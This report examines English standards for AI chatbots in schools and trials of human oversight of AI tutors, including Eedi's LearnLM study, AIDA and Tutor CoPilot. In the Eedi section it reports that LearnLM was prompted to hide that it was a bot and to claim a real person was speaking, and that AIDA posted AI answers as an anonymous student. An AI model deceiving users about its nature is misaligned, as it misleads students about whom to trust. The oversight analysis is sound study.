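The emotional and social standards would change the feel of many products. A chatbot should have no name, avatar or character that suggests a person, and should say "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data" instead of "I think". Role-play is allowed if it has a teaching purpose, a time limit and a clear frame, so a chatbot for practising French may still play a waiter. The manipulation standards also apply to products for teachers, and a lesson-planning assistant breaches them if it sounds certain without grounds. This is one of the few attempts by a regulator to calibrate users' trust through a product's tone.

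### What people get to decide

The standards give people a lot to read but very few decisions to make. The software has to wait for a person at only two points, and a supplier can design the product so that one of them never arises.

A product may have a coaching mode that gives hints and a research or writing mode where full solutions are easier to get. Before a student can switch from coaching to the other mode, the standards say the product should "create friction, or require teacher approval". A supplier that chooses friction could meet this requirement with a pop-up asking the student to confirm. Teacher approval would be a much stronger check, but a teacher would have to handle requests from a class of 28, so most suppliers will presumably choose the pop-up.

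The other is the time limit. The Department for Education expects a product to suggest breaks and then enforce a hard limit, which ends the session and locks the product until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can also override a hard limit if they record a reason. For instance, a teacher might give a student with dyslexia another twenty minutes to finish an essay. Recording the reason takes little effort, and a head of year could later use the records to see that one class's teacher overrides the limit every day. If a student reaches the limit at home in the evening, there may be nobody to reset it, and the student would have to stop their homework.

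Otherwise, staff receive information. Teachers get figures on cognitive offloading, how long each student spends with the product and how personal their exchanges with it are. "Local supervisors", a term the standards leave undefined, get alerts when a student looks for harmful content or writes something that may be a safeguarding concern. The safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection, gets the high-risk alerts. Administrators can set different permissions for different users.

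None of the standards requires a product to let teachers intervene in a live conversation. A product can meet every standard without offering a live view of the chat, a pause button, or a way to correct or replace the AI's last message. A teacher in the room can still close the laptop, or walk over to the student after getting an alert.

This omission is odd because a product that can end a session at a time limit and lock it until a teacher resets it already has most of the features needed for a stop button. The AI Act requires a stop control only for high-risk systems, so a supplier could sell the same tutoring chatbot in England and France without giving teachers in either country a way to stop it.

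### One message, from the student to the safeguarding lead

Suppose a fifteen-year-old is doing her maths homework with the school's chatbot one evening and types, "can't do these. doesn't matter, won't be here next week anyway." She may be going on holiday, or she may be thinking about suicide.

The product logs the message and has to classify it. The Department for Education lists signs of distress to detect, including negative emotional language, mentions of suicide or self-harm, phrases that suggest isolation, and a spike in night-time use. The message contains no obvious keyword, so the software has to rely on context. If it classifies the message as being about a student going on holiday, it sends no alert. The message stays in the log, but no standard calls for anyone to read it.

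If the software detects distress, it picks a response. The standards call for tiers of response, ranging from "soft signposting" towards support pages to a flag for the safeguarding lead, but do not specify which signs call for which tier. The choice of tier is the most important decision in the sequence because it determines whether any adult hears about the message that night. No person makes that choice when the message arrives, because the supplier's employees made it in advance when they set the threshold. The school may not know where they set it.

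Meanwhile, the chatbot's reply should direct the student to human help, such as a teacher, her family or a crisis service, and avoid any hint of secrecy. Its language should also be "non-validating and non-pathologising". "Non-pathologising" means that the reply should not treat her as ill. "Non-validating" is ambiguous. It could mean that the chatbot must not endorse the idea of self-harm, which is uncontroversial, or that it must not acknowledge how she feels, which could make the reply cold when she is in distress.

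The school enters a contact for flags when it sets up the product, and someone must confirm that contact before activation. This is a sensible requirement, since an alert is useless if it goes to a safeguarding lead who has left the school. The product should send high-risk alerts "within an agreed timescale", which could be ten minutes or the next school morning. If a student's message raises an alert in the evening, the longer timescale delays it overnight. Even a ten-minute alert might not be read that night, because the standards don't require anyone to be on duty.

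The safeguarding lead is the first person to make a decision about this particular student. The Department for Education's *Module 3 Developing the safe use of AI in education Transcript*, part of its training for staff, tells staff to handle any safeguarding concern under the statutory guidance *Keeping Children Safe in Education* and the school's own procedures, whether or not AI is involved. The lead might phone the family, call the emergency services, or find out that there really is a holiday. She has the training and authority to do this well, but she cannot join the conversation, and the standards do not settle whether the chatbot should carry on with the maths until she responds.

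So people make decisions both before the message, when they set thresholds, contacts and timescales, and after the alert. A school could check its arrangements by sending a few messages like this one from a test account at night and seeing who hears about them and when.

### Does withholding answers protect learning?

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on the rule against full answers. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, then students practised on problems and sat an exam on the same material without any help.

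The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice stage. The control group had only their textbooks and notes. The second group had GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time, which gave answers on request. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but was prompted to give hints without revealing the answer.

Teachers contributed a good deal to GPT Tutor. For each problem, its prompt contained the correct solution, common student mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. This mattered because GPT-4 was unreliable on the material. GPT Base gave the correct answer only about half the time.

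| | Score in practice, compared with control | Score in the unaided exam, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with GPT Base did better while they had the chatbot but worse once they lost it. Many had simply asked it for the answer. The students did not think they had learned less, so asking them how it was going would not have alerted a teacher to the problem.

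The experiment supports the general direction of the department's rule. A chatbot that gives answers freely can leave students worse off than no chatbot, and a guarded version avoided that harm. The support for the rule as written is weaker, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in withholding answers and in having the teachers' solutions and notes on mistakes, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also didn't test the department's compromise, in which the student gets the full solution after a genuine attempt.

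The standards require chatbots to withhold answers, but they don't require notes from teachers. Suppliers should consult educators regularly during development, which is very different from having a teacher list the mistakes she expects her class to make on a particular question. Part of the teacher's contribution matters less now, since current models can solve school mathematics far more reliably than GPT-4 could in 2023. It is much less clear whether they can predict the mistakes of a particular class as well as its teacher can.

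Students who used GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice but did no better in the exam. A product like this could comply with the standards on cognitive development, show low offloading and excellent practice scores on the teacher's dashboard, and still add nothing to what students can do alone, which only an unaided test would reveal. Under the standards, suppliers should publish a plan for measuring their product's effect on children's development, but no one is expected to compare a class's practice scores with its unaided work, so the teacher would have to do this on her own initiative.

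### Monitoring and privacy

To detect that a student is becoming dependent on a chatbot, the software has to track how often she greets it, how late she uses it, how reluctant she is to end a session and what she tells it about her family. The department wants products to do all of this, and also to store as little personal data as possible and restrict access to authorised staff.

It compromises by dividing the information between people. Teachers should learn how personally and emotionally engaged each student is and what kind of things the student shares, but the report should not directly disclose the content. The safeguarding lead is told about worrying patterns. This is better than giving every teacher the transcripts, but a teacher who reads "family circumstances, frequent" in a report learns something private about a student without learning whether it matters. The sensible course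 is to pass it to the safeguarding lead, which adds to the lead's workload.

The standards also refer companies to the Information Commissioner's code for children's services, under which a service should tell children clearly if it monitors them. That is right, but a student who knows that the school's chatbot reports distress may confide instead in the chatbot on her phone, where no safeguarding lead will hear of it. Nobody seems to know how often this happens.

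### Alerts and workload

Even an accurate detector can overwhelm a safeguarding lead with false alerts, because almost all messages to a maths tutoring chatbot are harmless. For example, 1,000 students who each send the chatbot 40 messages a week would send 40,000 in total, of which four might be serious. A detector that caught all four but wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless messages would produce about 44 alerts a week, 40 of them false. Reviewing them at fifteen minutes each would take the safeguarding lead eleven hours.

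These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any rare event. False alarms are even more likely because the department counts references to depression, anxiety and psychosis as signs of distress, so an essay on *Macbeth* could match several. The supplier can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system will then miss ambiguous messages first, such as "won't be here next week anyway".

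After a month of false alarms, a safeguarding lead may begin to skim the alerts. This is the opposite of automation bias, because she now relies on the detector too little when an alert is real. The Department for Education acknowledges the workload problem only once, when it says reports on prohibited content should be readable by non-experts and not too burdensome. It doesn't limit false alerts or require suppliers to publish their detectors' error rates. Either measure would help a school more than another category of alert.

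### Detailed rules on thin evidence

The Education Endowment Foundation, which funds research on what works in English schools, opened a fund to study how much cognitive offloading occurs, five months after the department told companies to measure it. Kenney (2026) reports in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning* that the money is meant to fill an "urgent evidence gap". Chantler-Hicks reports in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that experts responding to the government's AI tutoring plans described the evidence as "in its infancy".

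At least one rule is hard to reconcile with older research. Under the standards, products should not give complete worked examples by default, and exceptions are limited to specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge. John Sweller and Graham Cooper found in the 1980s that students new to a type of algebra problem often did better on similar problems after studying worked examples than after solving problems themselves. Many later studies have found the same. The benefit is greatest for beginners, so worked examples are more useful for new material than for review. A teacher who wants her class to study three solved equations before trying one would have to argue that her lesson qualifies as an exception.

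The department could fairly reply that it can't wait five years for trials while students use these products every day. It calls its lists a minimum and says it may change them as evidence comes in. Detailed rules are also easier to check than outcomes. A teacher can find out in five minutes whether a chatbot gives away the answer to 3x + 6 = 15, but she can't find out whether it "supports cognitive development". The rule against handing over answers seems well enough supported to keep, with a wider exception for worked examples that a teacher has chosen. The ban on "I think" is a precaution with little downside.

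### The proposal to certify products

Until recently, the government was reluctant to go beyond guidance. In *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*, the 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for children's rights online, criticises ministers for rejecting amendments to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would have set clear standards for classroom technology. Ministers promised only to "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI.

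The consultation, *Introducing a certification scheme for assuring edtech and AI product safety*, opened on 10 November 2026. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department would run the scheme itself and assess whether products meet safety requirements. Ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. The scheme would cover filtering software and school record systems as well as chatbots. *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026) adds that it would include AI tutoring tools, whose makers would have to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

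A certificate would spare schools from investigating every supplier themselves, which few can do. Its value depends on what the assessors examine. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten educational platforms, told Parliament in written evidence that current approaches rely on documents and do not test whether systems operate safely in real conditions. It wants independent audits of how systems behave in practice.

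That criticism applies especially to safeguarding alerts. A supplier can document a crisis protocol thoroughly and still have a detector that misses most indirect messages. An assessor could instead send the product several hundred scripted messages, some worrying and some harmless, and publish how many of each set off an alert. The assessor should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the underlying model, because the old result may no longer hold.

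Even a good certificate would cover only the product. It can't show that the safeguarding lead at a given school reads her alerts, that she has time to, or that anyone looks at the offloading report. These are the conditions for meaningful control, and the school is responsible for them. A head teacher may mistakenly treat the certificate as proof that the whole arrangement is safe, which is a version of Green's worry about oversight requirements.

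### The national tutoring programme

The government is also helping to develop AI tutors, which must meet the product safety standards. It announced in January 2026 that it would trial them in English schools. The press release *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, of 16 April, describes tutors in English, maths, science and modern languages for students in Years 9 and 10, who are roughly 13 to 15 years old. The tools could reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged students a year. Companies must design them with teachers, and schools would begin testing them in the summer under teacher supervision. The government aims to make successful tools available nationally from 2027.

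Eight suppliers, including Google, Pearson and Eedi, won equal shares of a £2.88 million contract, and tutors immediately objected. Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* quotes Carl Morris, vice-president of the Tutors' Association, as saying there was "no guarantee that an educator will be in the loop" when a child uses the tools. He added that designing a product with teachers is different from having an educator involved in the learning. John Nichols, the association's president, said one teacher in a classroom could not look at every interaction in detail, and asked what would happen if a child disclosed a safeguarding concern.

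The association has a commercial interest here, since its members sell what the programme would provide, but its doubts could still be justified, and others share them. The Schools Week article *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* cites a National Education Union survey in which only 14% of members in English state schools supported AI tutoring.

Susan Acland-Hood, the department's permanent secretary, had recently set out its position in evidence to Parliament's education committee. According to Kenney, she said the tools would complement teacher-led lessons, she did not expect rows of students in front of screens, and the department would drop the idea if careful testing showed it did not work. She said the tools were for "out-of-classroom things, such as homework support".

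This answers the fear that AI will replace teachers, but it strengthens the tutors' objection, because no teacher is watching when students do homework. If the pilots take place mainly in supervised classrooms, they will also reveal little about how students use the tools alone in the evening. However, *AI Classroom Tutors*, the government's page on the programme, mentions exploring how the tools fit with lessons inside and outside the classroom, so the pilots may cover this. The same page describes new national benchmarks that will test how AI models respond to typical classroom exchanges and safeguarding situations. The benchmarks should identify some bad models before a trial begins, although for now the government does not intend them to guide schools' choices.

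Morris is right that the standards do not require an educator to be present, and the programme promises teacher supervision only for the tests. Teachers will get information about students' progress and knowledge gaps, which they can use in the next lesson. That is probably enough for a student stuck on an equation, but the student who typed her message at 9.40 in the evening depends entirely on the detector and on whoever receives its alerts. Eedi has already tried a much stricter arrangement, pre-approval by human tutors.

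## Eedi and LearnLM: a human tutor approves every message

Eedi, a London company, runs a maths platform that hundreds of UK secondary schools use in lessons. In early summer 2025 it ran a trial with Google in which an AI model tutored students by text chat, and a human tutor had to approve each message before the student saw it. The tutors sent about three-quarters of the AI's messages unchanged. Some readers have since taken that figure as evidence that the AI could tutor alone.

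### From a wrong answer to an approved message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a seven-week trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15, in five schools whose classes already spent an hour a week on Eedi. Seventeen tutors, all qualified teachers, were on call online during class hours. These tutors, rather than the students' own teachers, reviewed the AI's messages.

The researchers first randomly assigned 91 students to a control group, which got only pre-written hints, and 74 to a tutoring group. Then, whenever a student in the tutoring group began a session, the platform randomly gave it either to a tutor working alone or to the AI with a tutor supervising. A student could get both kinds of session in one lesson, and each tutor did both. The researchers could therefore compare the two on the same students, which let them learn something from only five schools.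 But because students got a mix of both, the trial can't show the effects of months of AI tutoring.

Suppose a student is asked for the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2 and chooses 0 instead of 16. Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and the company has linked each wrong option to a misconception, so her choice suggests that she took −4 × −2 to be −8. The platform alerts the tutors, and one of them opens a session. If the session goes to the AI, the platform sends a system prompt to LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google trained further for teaching. The prompt contains the question, her answer, the misconception and a prediction of how well she will do on the quiz, along with instructions to ask one short question at a time and not to give the answer. LearnLM might draft "What do you get when you multiply two negative numbers?" The tutor approves, edits or replaces the draft before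 the platform sends it. Each time the student replies, LearnLM drafts another message for the tutor to review.

The researchers asked the tutors to revise each draft until they would be satisfied to send it themselves. The tutors had most of what meaningful control requires. They could see the question and the conversation, knew how to teach maths, and could change anything in the draft. Whether they had enough time depended on how many students they were helping at once.

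### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. About 73 of the edits changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Counting those as approvals raises the approval rate to 76.4%, the figure in the researchers' summary. Eedi's press release uses the same definition of minimal but gives the share with "no or minimal" edits as 82.3%, and doesn't explain the difference.

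A typical supervised session had about eight turns, so at these rates a tutor changed about two messages per session. The same result looks worse when counted per session, but this figure is probably more useful to a school because a student goes through a whole session.

The researchers sorted the edits by their apparent purpose:

| Reason for the edit | Share of edits | LearnLM's draft | What the tutor sent |
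|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | Told a student that her answer was correct, then asked her to explain why | Told her that it was correct and gave the explanation |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | "But what does subtracting 0 from 20 tell you in this context?" | "So how many students are in the class?" |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | "Okay 6 is a factor of 6, that's true!" | "Great 6 is a factor of 6, that's true!" |

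Nobody asked the tutors to explain their edits as they worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, sorted the edits into categories afterwards. Two researchers then refined the categories, and two expert tutors checked each case.

Pacing came up in all five interviews with tutors. LearnLM was instructed to be Socratic, leading students to the answer by asking questions, and it often kept asking after the student had understood. One tutor described a child who says he gets it, knows what he is doing and wants to go now. Tutors edited about one draft in nine for pacing. Without a tutor, those students would have faced another question, and some would presumably have stopped trying.

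The paper's main text presents pacing and tone as the two primary motives for edits and leaves clarity to an appendix, although clarity edits make up a third of the total and affected about one draft in twelve. Few of these drafts contained a false statement. The example in the table is more typical. It is a correct question, but so abstract that a struggling student may not understand it.

When tutors edited for tone, they mostly added warmth or removed false cheer. One said that LearnLM's emojis seemed fake and that students noticed. Another liked to greet a student as someone she had already helped twice, which LearnLM could not do because its prompt contained nothing about earlier sessions.

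### What the students learned

The researchers measured whether the student got the same question right on a second try, whether she got any later question in that short unit right, and whether she got the first question of the next unit right. The last measure is the most interesting because the next unit covers a new topic and she answers its first question without help. The brackets show 95% credible intervals. Given the data and the researchers' model, the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside the interval.

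| | Hint only | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% [63.8, 66.9] | 91.2% [88.5, 93.6] | 93.0% [90.4, 95.3] |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% [85.7, 88.0] | 94.9% [92.6, 96.8] | 95.4% [93.1, 97.1] |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% [54.2, 58.2] | 60.7% [55.8, 65.4] | 66.2% [61.1, 71.2] |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat a hint on the first two measures and were about equal to each other. On the next topic, students did 5.5 percentage points better after a supervised LearnLM session than after a session with a tutor alone. The interval for that difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large benefit. The researchers put the probability of some advantage at 93.6%.

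That is encouraging for a small first trial, but it probably overstates the certainty a little. The comparison rests on 704 sessions from at most 74 students, and sessions with the same student tend to be similar. The analysis, as described, adjusts for each student's earlier performance but not for this clustering, so the real uncertainty is likely to be wider. The outcome is also a single multiple-choice question, answered on the same day.

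Bibi Groot of Eedi, who led the study with Kevin McKee of Google, suggests that the supervised AI may have done better than experienced teachers because LearnLM made students reason through their misconceptions, while the human tutors tended to spot and fix them as fast as they could. Craig Barton relates her hypothesis in Eedi's *AI in Education #7*. One tutor told the researchers that the AI gave the kind of feedback she would like to give if she had more time.

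If Groot is right, tutors who made the most common edit, cutting a question short and supplying the explanation, may have spared the student some boredom or may have removed the step the student would have learned from. In the pacing example above, the student had picked the right answer from only four options, and LearnLM's follow-up would have shown whether she understood it or had guessed. The trial can't show which edits helped, or how much the AI and the tutor each contributed to the learning results. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third kind of session in which LearnLM's drafts went out unreviewed, and they had good reason not to try that on children in a first study.

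### What an approval rate can show

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same figure. SCALE, a Stanford University initiative that reviews research on AI in schools, writes in its *Research Notes* that the results suggest AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) concludes that without human oversight, even a model fine-tuned for teaching may not consistently identify what a student needs.

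The evidence fits the second reading better. A tutor may approve a draft because she judged it good or because she skimmed it and let it through, which is automation bias, and the approval count is the same either way. On the feedback platform Tutoria, where teachers accepted a similar share of drafts, about half of the teachers never edited one. The Eedi researchers published no figures for individual tutors, so readers can't tell whether any of the seventeen approved everything.

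Some of the tutors' edits suggest that they were paying attention. Some deleted a single emoji from a message, so they had at least looked at it. In one draft, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. A tutor who was approving drafts without reading them carefully would probably have missed that error.

There are also reasons to expect that tutors sometimes deferred to the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Tutors on Eedi could approve a draft without typing anything, but to rewrite it they had to compose a message while other students waited. They also grew more comfortable with AI during the trial, from an average of 3.4 out of 5 to 3.9, and one said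 she had come to feel disappointed when a session arrived without the AI's suggestions. This doesn't show that the tutors missed errors, but it means their approval doesn't prove there were none.

The usual way to tell whether tutors approve drafts because the drafts are good or because they defer to the AI is to plant errors in some drafts and count how many the tutors catch. Doing that with real students would be wrong, since any error a tutor missed would reach a child. But after the trial the researchers ran a simulation in which some of the tutors played the students, and they could have planted errors there without harming anyone.

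A hospital study shows how much a separate check of AI drafts can add. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers checked 50 AI-drafted discharge notes and found one that described procedures nobody had carried out, including fitting a splint. Six doctors had each worked from that draft. Five removed the false procedures, and the least experienced left them in. One error is far too few to estimate a rate, but the researchers could see who had missed it because they had checked the draft themselves.

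Even if tutors reviewed every draft carefully, the approval rate would only measure how good LearnLM's next message is when a qualified teacher has checked all the previous ones. LearnLM wrote each draft from the conversation so far, including the tutor's corrections. If a tutor rewrote the second message because the student was getting frustrated, the third draft responded to a calmer student. Without supervision, LearnLM would have sent its original message and had to deal with the student's reaction. It would probably do worse alone, though nobody knows by how much.

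### Where the researchers looked for errors

The trial's other well-known figure is that only 0.1% of LearnLM's messages contained a factual error. Google Cloud gives it on a product page as a share of "all messages", and Eedi attributes it in a press release to an audit of everything the AI generated.

The researchers calculated the error rate out of 3,617 drafts, but they appear to have checked only the 926 that tutors edited. According to the results section, tutors reviewed "the corpus of edits and re-writes" after the trial, and the appendix describes the same coding process for modified drafts. Tutors had sent the other 2,691 drafts unchanged. The review found five errors and nothing harmful in the edited drafts, an error rate of about 0.5%.

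The five errors were mostly small. Besides the error about the highest common factor, LearnLM inserted a Chinese word for "triangle", referred to three numbers when there were two, and twice misreported which answer the student had chosen. In each case, the tutor fixed the message before it went out.

So the five errors are only the ones that tutors caught. Any error they missed would have reached a student in an unedited draft. If the tutors caught half of all errors, another five got through. If they caught one in five, another 20 got through. That is only about 0.6% of drafts, but at eight drafts a session it would put an uncorrected error in about one session in 23, and the student would have no warning. The actual error rate could easily be much lower. Two maths teachers could find out by reading the unedited messages, which Eedi has on file.

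The correction to the highest common factor also shows that an edit's length is a poor measure of its importance. It took one character, so it counts among the "minimal" changes in the 76.4%, while replacing "Nearly!" with "Not quite!" elsewhere counts as eight characters. A school that monitors its own tutors' edits should check the content of each edit before its length.

Barton, who helped to create Eedi, thinks he made more mistakes as a classroom teacher than LearnLM did. The trial could have tested whether the human tutors did too, but the researchers didn't report an equivalent audit of the messages that tutors wrote alone, so there is no human error rate to compare with LearnLM's.

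### Who ran the trial, and what students knew

Google built LearnLM, Eedi sells the platform, and employees of the two companies led the study and wrote the paper. Google DeepMind's own research ethics committee approved the study. Company research can be sound, and the paper describes the work as exploratory and includes the edits that make the product look worst. But independent evaluation is better, and Eedi had it for an earlier two-year trial of its platform without an AI tutor, which a team led by the academic Steve Higgins evaluated.

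The publicity overstated the paper's findings. In the press release, Eedi's chief executive, Ben Caulfield, calls the research "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely deliver teaching of this quality at scale. Barton later wrote, correctly, that it was not definitive proof. The study received attention partly because it was one of only 20 causal studies of AI in schools that Stanford SCALE had counted in March 2026. By November there were 52, according to Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026).

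When students agreed to take part, the researchers told them that their tutors might rely on AI. The chat window looked the same in every session, so students could not tell which messages an AI had drafted. The system prompt also gave LearnLM a human first name, instructed it not to reveal that it was a bot, and included a stock reply telling rude students that they were speaking to a real person.

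There was a scientific reason not to label the sessions as human or AI. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students had one session with a tutor they believed was human and another with a tutor they believed was an AI, although the same person wrote the feedback in both. Some said they wrote more casually to the "human" and more bluntly to the "AI". Labels might have changed how Eedi's students behaved too, and the researchers could not then have separated the effect of the label from the effect of the teaching.

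For the same reason, the results may not carry over to a product that discloses that it is an AI, as is now expected under the English standards of 2026 and the EU's disclosure rule. The reminder about a real person was roughly true in the trial because a tutor read every message, but it would be a lie if a company kept the prompt and removed the tutor.

### Two seconds per draft

If a class of 30 students chats with an AI tutor, each student writes about once a minute, and one teacher approves every reply, she has about two seconds for each draft. That is too little time to read the student's message and the draft, decide whether the draft suits the student, and fix it if it doesn't. If she takes ten seconds per draft, she can serve six students, provided she does nothing else.

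The researchers found a similar limit in a simulation. Six tutors did their normal job while six others played students and opened a new session every minute. Each run ended when the working tutor pressed a help button or left a student waiting for more than a minute.

| | Tutor alone | Tutor approving LearnLM's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions at once, at the limit | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
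| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

With LearnLM, tutors could handle about 50% more conversations at once. But each conversation took longer, so the number they finished in an hour rose by only 16%. The researchers call this an informal test and warn against reading much into it. Still, 41 sessions an hour with eight drafts each is about 330 drafts, or one every eleven seconds, and tutors began to fail at that pace. The teacher with 30 students would have to work five times faster.

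Eedi avoids this problem mainly by limiting when the AI talks. A session starts automatically only after a wrong answer, stays on that one misconception and ends within minutes. The 74 students in the tutoring group had 971 such sessions in seven weeks. If each student spent an hour a week on the platform, that is about two sessions per student per hour, so a class of 30 would need 50 to 60 sessions an hour. One tutor approving drafts could handle about 41 an hour if they were spread evenly. A school would therefore need one or two tutors online for each class. This is possible, but the class teacher could not be one of them while teaching.

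The AI would only slightly reduce the number of tutors needed, however. At the simulated rates, such a class needs about 1.4 tutors to approve drafts, compared with about 1.6 to tutor unaided. A supervised session costs 86p, and less than half a penny of that pays for the AI. Because the human check is almost the entire expense, any company that wants to offer cheap tutoring has a strong financial reason to decide that the check is no longer necessary.

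Three of the five tutors whom the researchers interviewed said that approving drafts had taught them something, a benefit that these costs don't include. One, who had always tried to identify the misconception herself, began asking students why they thought their answer was right. Another compared approving drafts to watching a colleague teach. What the tutors learned may also have made LearnLM's advantage look smaller, since the same tutors then taught better in the sessions they ran alone.

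### AIDA: approval without a student waiting

Reviewing messages in a live chat is hard because a student is waiting for the reply, but students expect to wait in a university course forum. *Oversight in Action* (Qiao, Denny and Giacaman, 2024) describes AIDA, a system that drafted forum answers for the instructor of a second-year programming course with 307 students at the University of Auckland.

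AIDA gave instructors more control than Eedi gave its tutors. When a student posted a question, the instructor decided whether to use the AI. The instructor could have AIDA search the course materials and last year's forum for relevant passages. He or she could then choose which passages GPT-4 should use and add instructions, such as to explain the answer for someone new to the software. GPT-4 then wrote a draft that only the instructor could see. The instructor could delete a poor draft and ask for another.

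Over six weeks, the instructor used AIDA for 95 of the 253 questions that the researchers could analyse. More than half of the 95 published answers had fewer than ten edits (additions or removals), and most edits were removals. For example, when one student asked about a single detail of an assignment, the instructor cut a whole code sample from AIDA's answer. The instructor made no changes to AIDA's answer about when a lecture recording would appear.

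This is only weak evidence that reviewers leave most drafts alone even when they have plenty of time, and therefore that the Eedi tutors' approvals weren't simply a result of haste. The count of edits can understate or overstate the problems with the drafts. It covers only published answers, so it misses the failed drafts that the instructor, in an interview, described often deleting before asking again with better instructions. It also includes edits that had nothing to do with quality, because the instructor sometimes generated a draft only to obtain an anonymous post, then replaced the text with a sentence of their own. And with a single instructor, who chose which questions to give to AIDA, the results may reflect one person's habits.

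Other reviewers, who had no student waiting for a reply, have changed more of the AI's wording. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), university teaching assistants could start from an AI's draft when they wrote feedback on students' work. Their final feedback scored an average of 0.60 against the drafts on a measure of shared wording, where 1 means identical. Having more time is one possible explanation. Another is that feedback on an assignment is longer and more specific than a line of chat, so they had more to rework.

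AIDA also shows that having time doesn't guarantee the other conditions of control. The instructor sometimes used it instead of searching the web for questions they couldn't answer. An instructor who doesn't know the answer can check whether an explanation is clear and test any code in it, but can't check it against their own knowledge. But to the student, the answer looks as if an expert has approved it.

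An AI's answer may also look like a classmate's. Around three-quarters of the instructor's requests for a draft used an option that posted the answer as if an anonymous student had written it. The aim was to encourage students to help one another, and some did reply to the AI as though it were a peer. Students knew that the forum contained an AI but not which posts it had written, so they could not judge how much to trust each one. They might reasonably have doubted an answer that seemed to come from an anonymous classmate, even though their instructor had checked it.

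### After approval

Eedi plans to stop checking every message. Barton describes a move to a human on the loop, with software that alerts a tutor when a conversation goes off track. The tutor would then spend her time on the students who need her instead of approving messages as simple as "great". Eedi would also depend on its alerts, because a tutor who no longer reads the conversations can't notice problems the software fails to flag.

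Eedi's *Launched*, a blog post from the spring of 2026, describes a second trial with Google DeepMind, involving 1,525 students in ten schools, in which a tutor still reviewed every AI message. Brazão (2026) had registered the design in advance in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*. The design improves on the first trial by keeping each student in one group throughout and by using a standardised maths test as the main outcome. It compares hints, human tutors, an AI given only the current question, and an AI also given the student's history. No group gets the AI without a tutor, so this trial can't show what the approvals add either. Eedi expected results by September 2026, but none appear to be public as of early December.

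*Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) is the registration for a larger, Harvard-led trial of Eedi in 28 UK schools, with a planned 15,000 students, for the school year that began in September 2026. After a wrong answer, the AI opens a conversation with the student. A human tutor joins if the student asks for help, and the registration doesn't mention anyone approving the AI's messages. Tutoring on request would be enough for students who know they are stuck, but not for those who have accepted a wrong explanation and so have no reason to ask.

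## Tutor CoPilot: the AI advises and the human speaks

In Eedi's newest trial, the AI opens the conversation and the student can call in a human. In Tutor CoPilot, which Stanford University researchers built with the online tutoring company FEV Tutor, a human tutor writes to the student and can ask the AI for suggestions, but the student never interacts with the AI.

### From a wrong answer to a suggestion

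Suppose a ten-year-old is asked whether 0.45 or 0.5 is larger and picks 0.45 because 45 is more than 5. The tutor sees the problem, a shared whiteboard and a chat window. She could type "Please try again", as FEV's tutors often did, or click a button to see three possible replies, each following a different teaching strategy. One might simplify the question ("Which is more, 4 tenths or 5 tenths?"), another offer a similar problem about money, and a third work through an example. She can edit a reply, ask for a new version or pick from seven more strategies before she sends anything to the student.

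Tutor CoPilot's suggested strategies include giving the student the solution. The English standards would have a chatbot withhold the solution until the student has made a genuine attempt, a condition that is hard to write into software. With Tutor CoPilot, the tutor judges whether the student has tried.

GPT-4 writes the suggestions. Language models tend to repeat the same few strategies without guidance, so Tutor CoPilot uses a method called Bridge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed it in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023). They had experienced teachers think aloud while responding to students' mistakes, and broke the teachers' reasoning into decisions: what kind of mistake it is, which strategy suits it, and what the teacher wants the reply to achieve. They then turned those decisions into instructions for the model. American teachers rated the resulting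 replies higher than the ones FEV's tutors had originally written.

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes two privacy measures. Software replaces the student's and tutor's names with placeholders, and it sends OpenAI only the ten most recent messages. A phone number or a story about the student's family can still reach OpenAI. Sending fewer messages would expose less, but tutors in pilot tests preferred suggestions that drew on more of the conversation. The model also doesn't receive the whiteboard's contents, so if the student did her working there, its suggestions are based only on what she typed.

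### What the trial found

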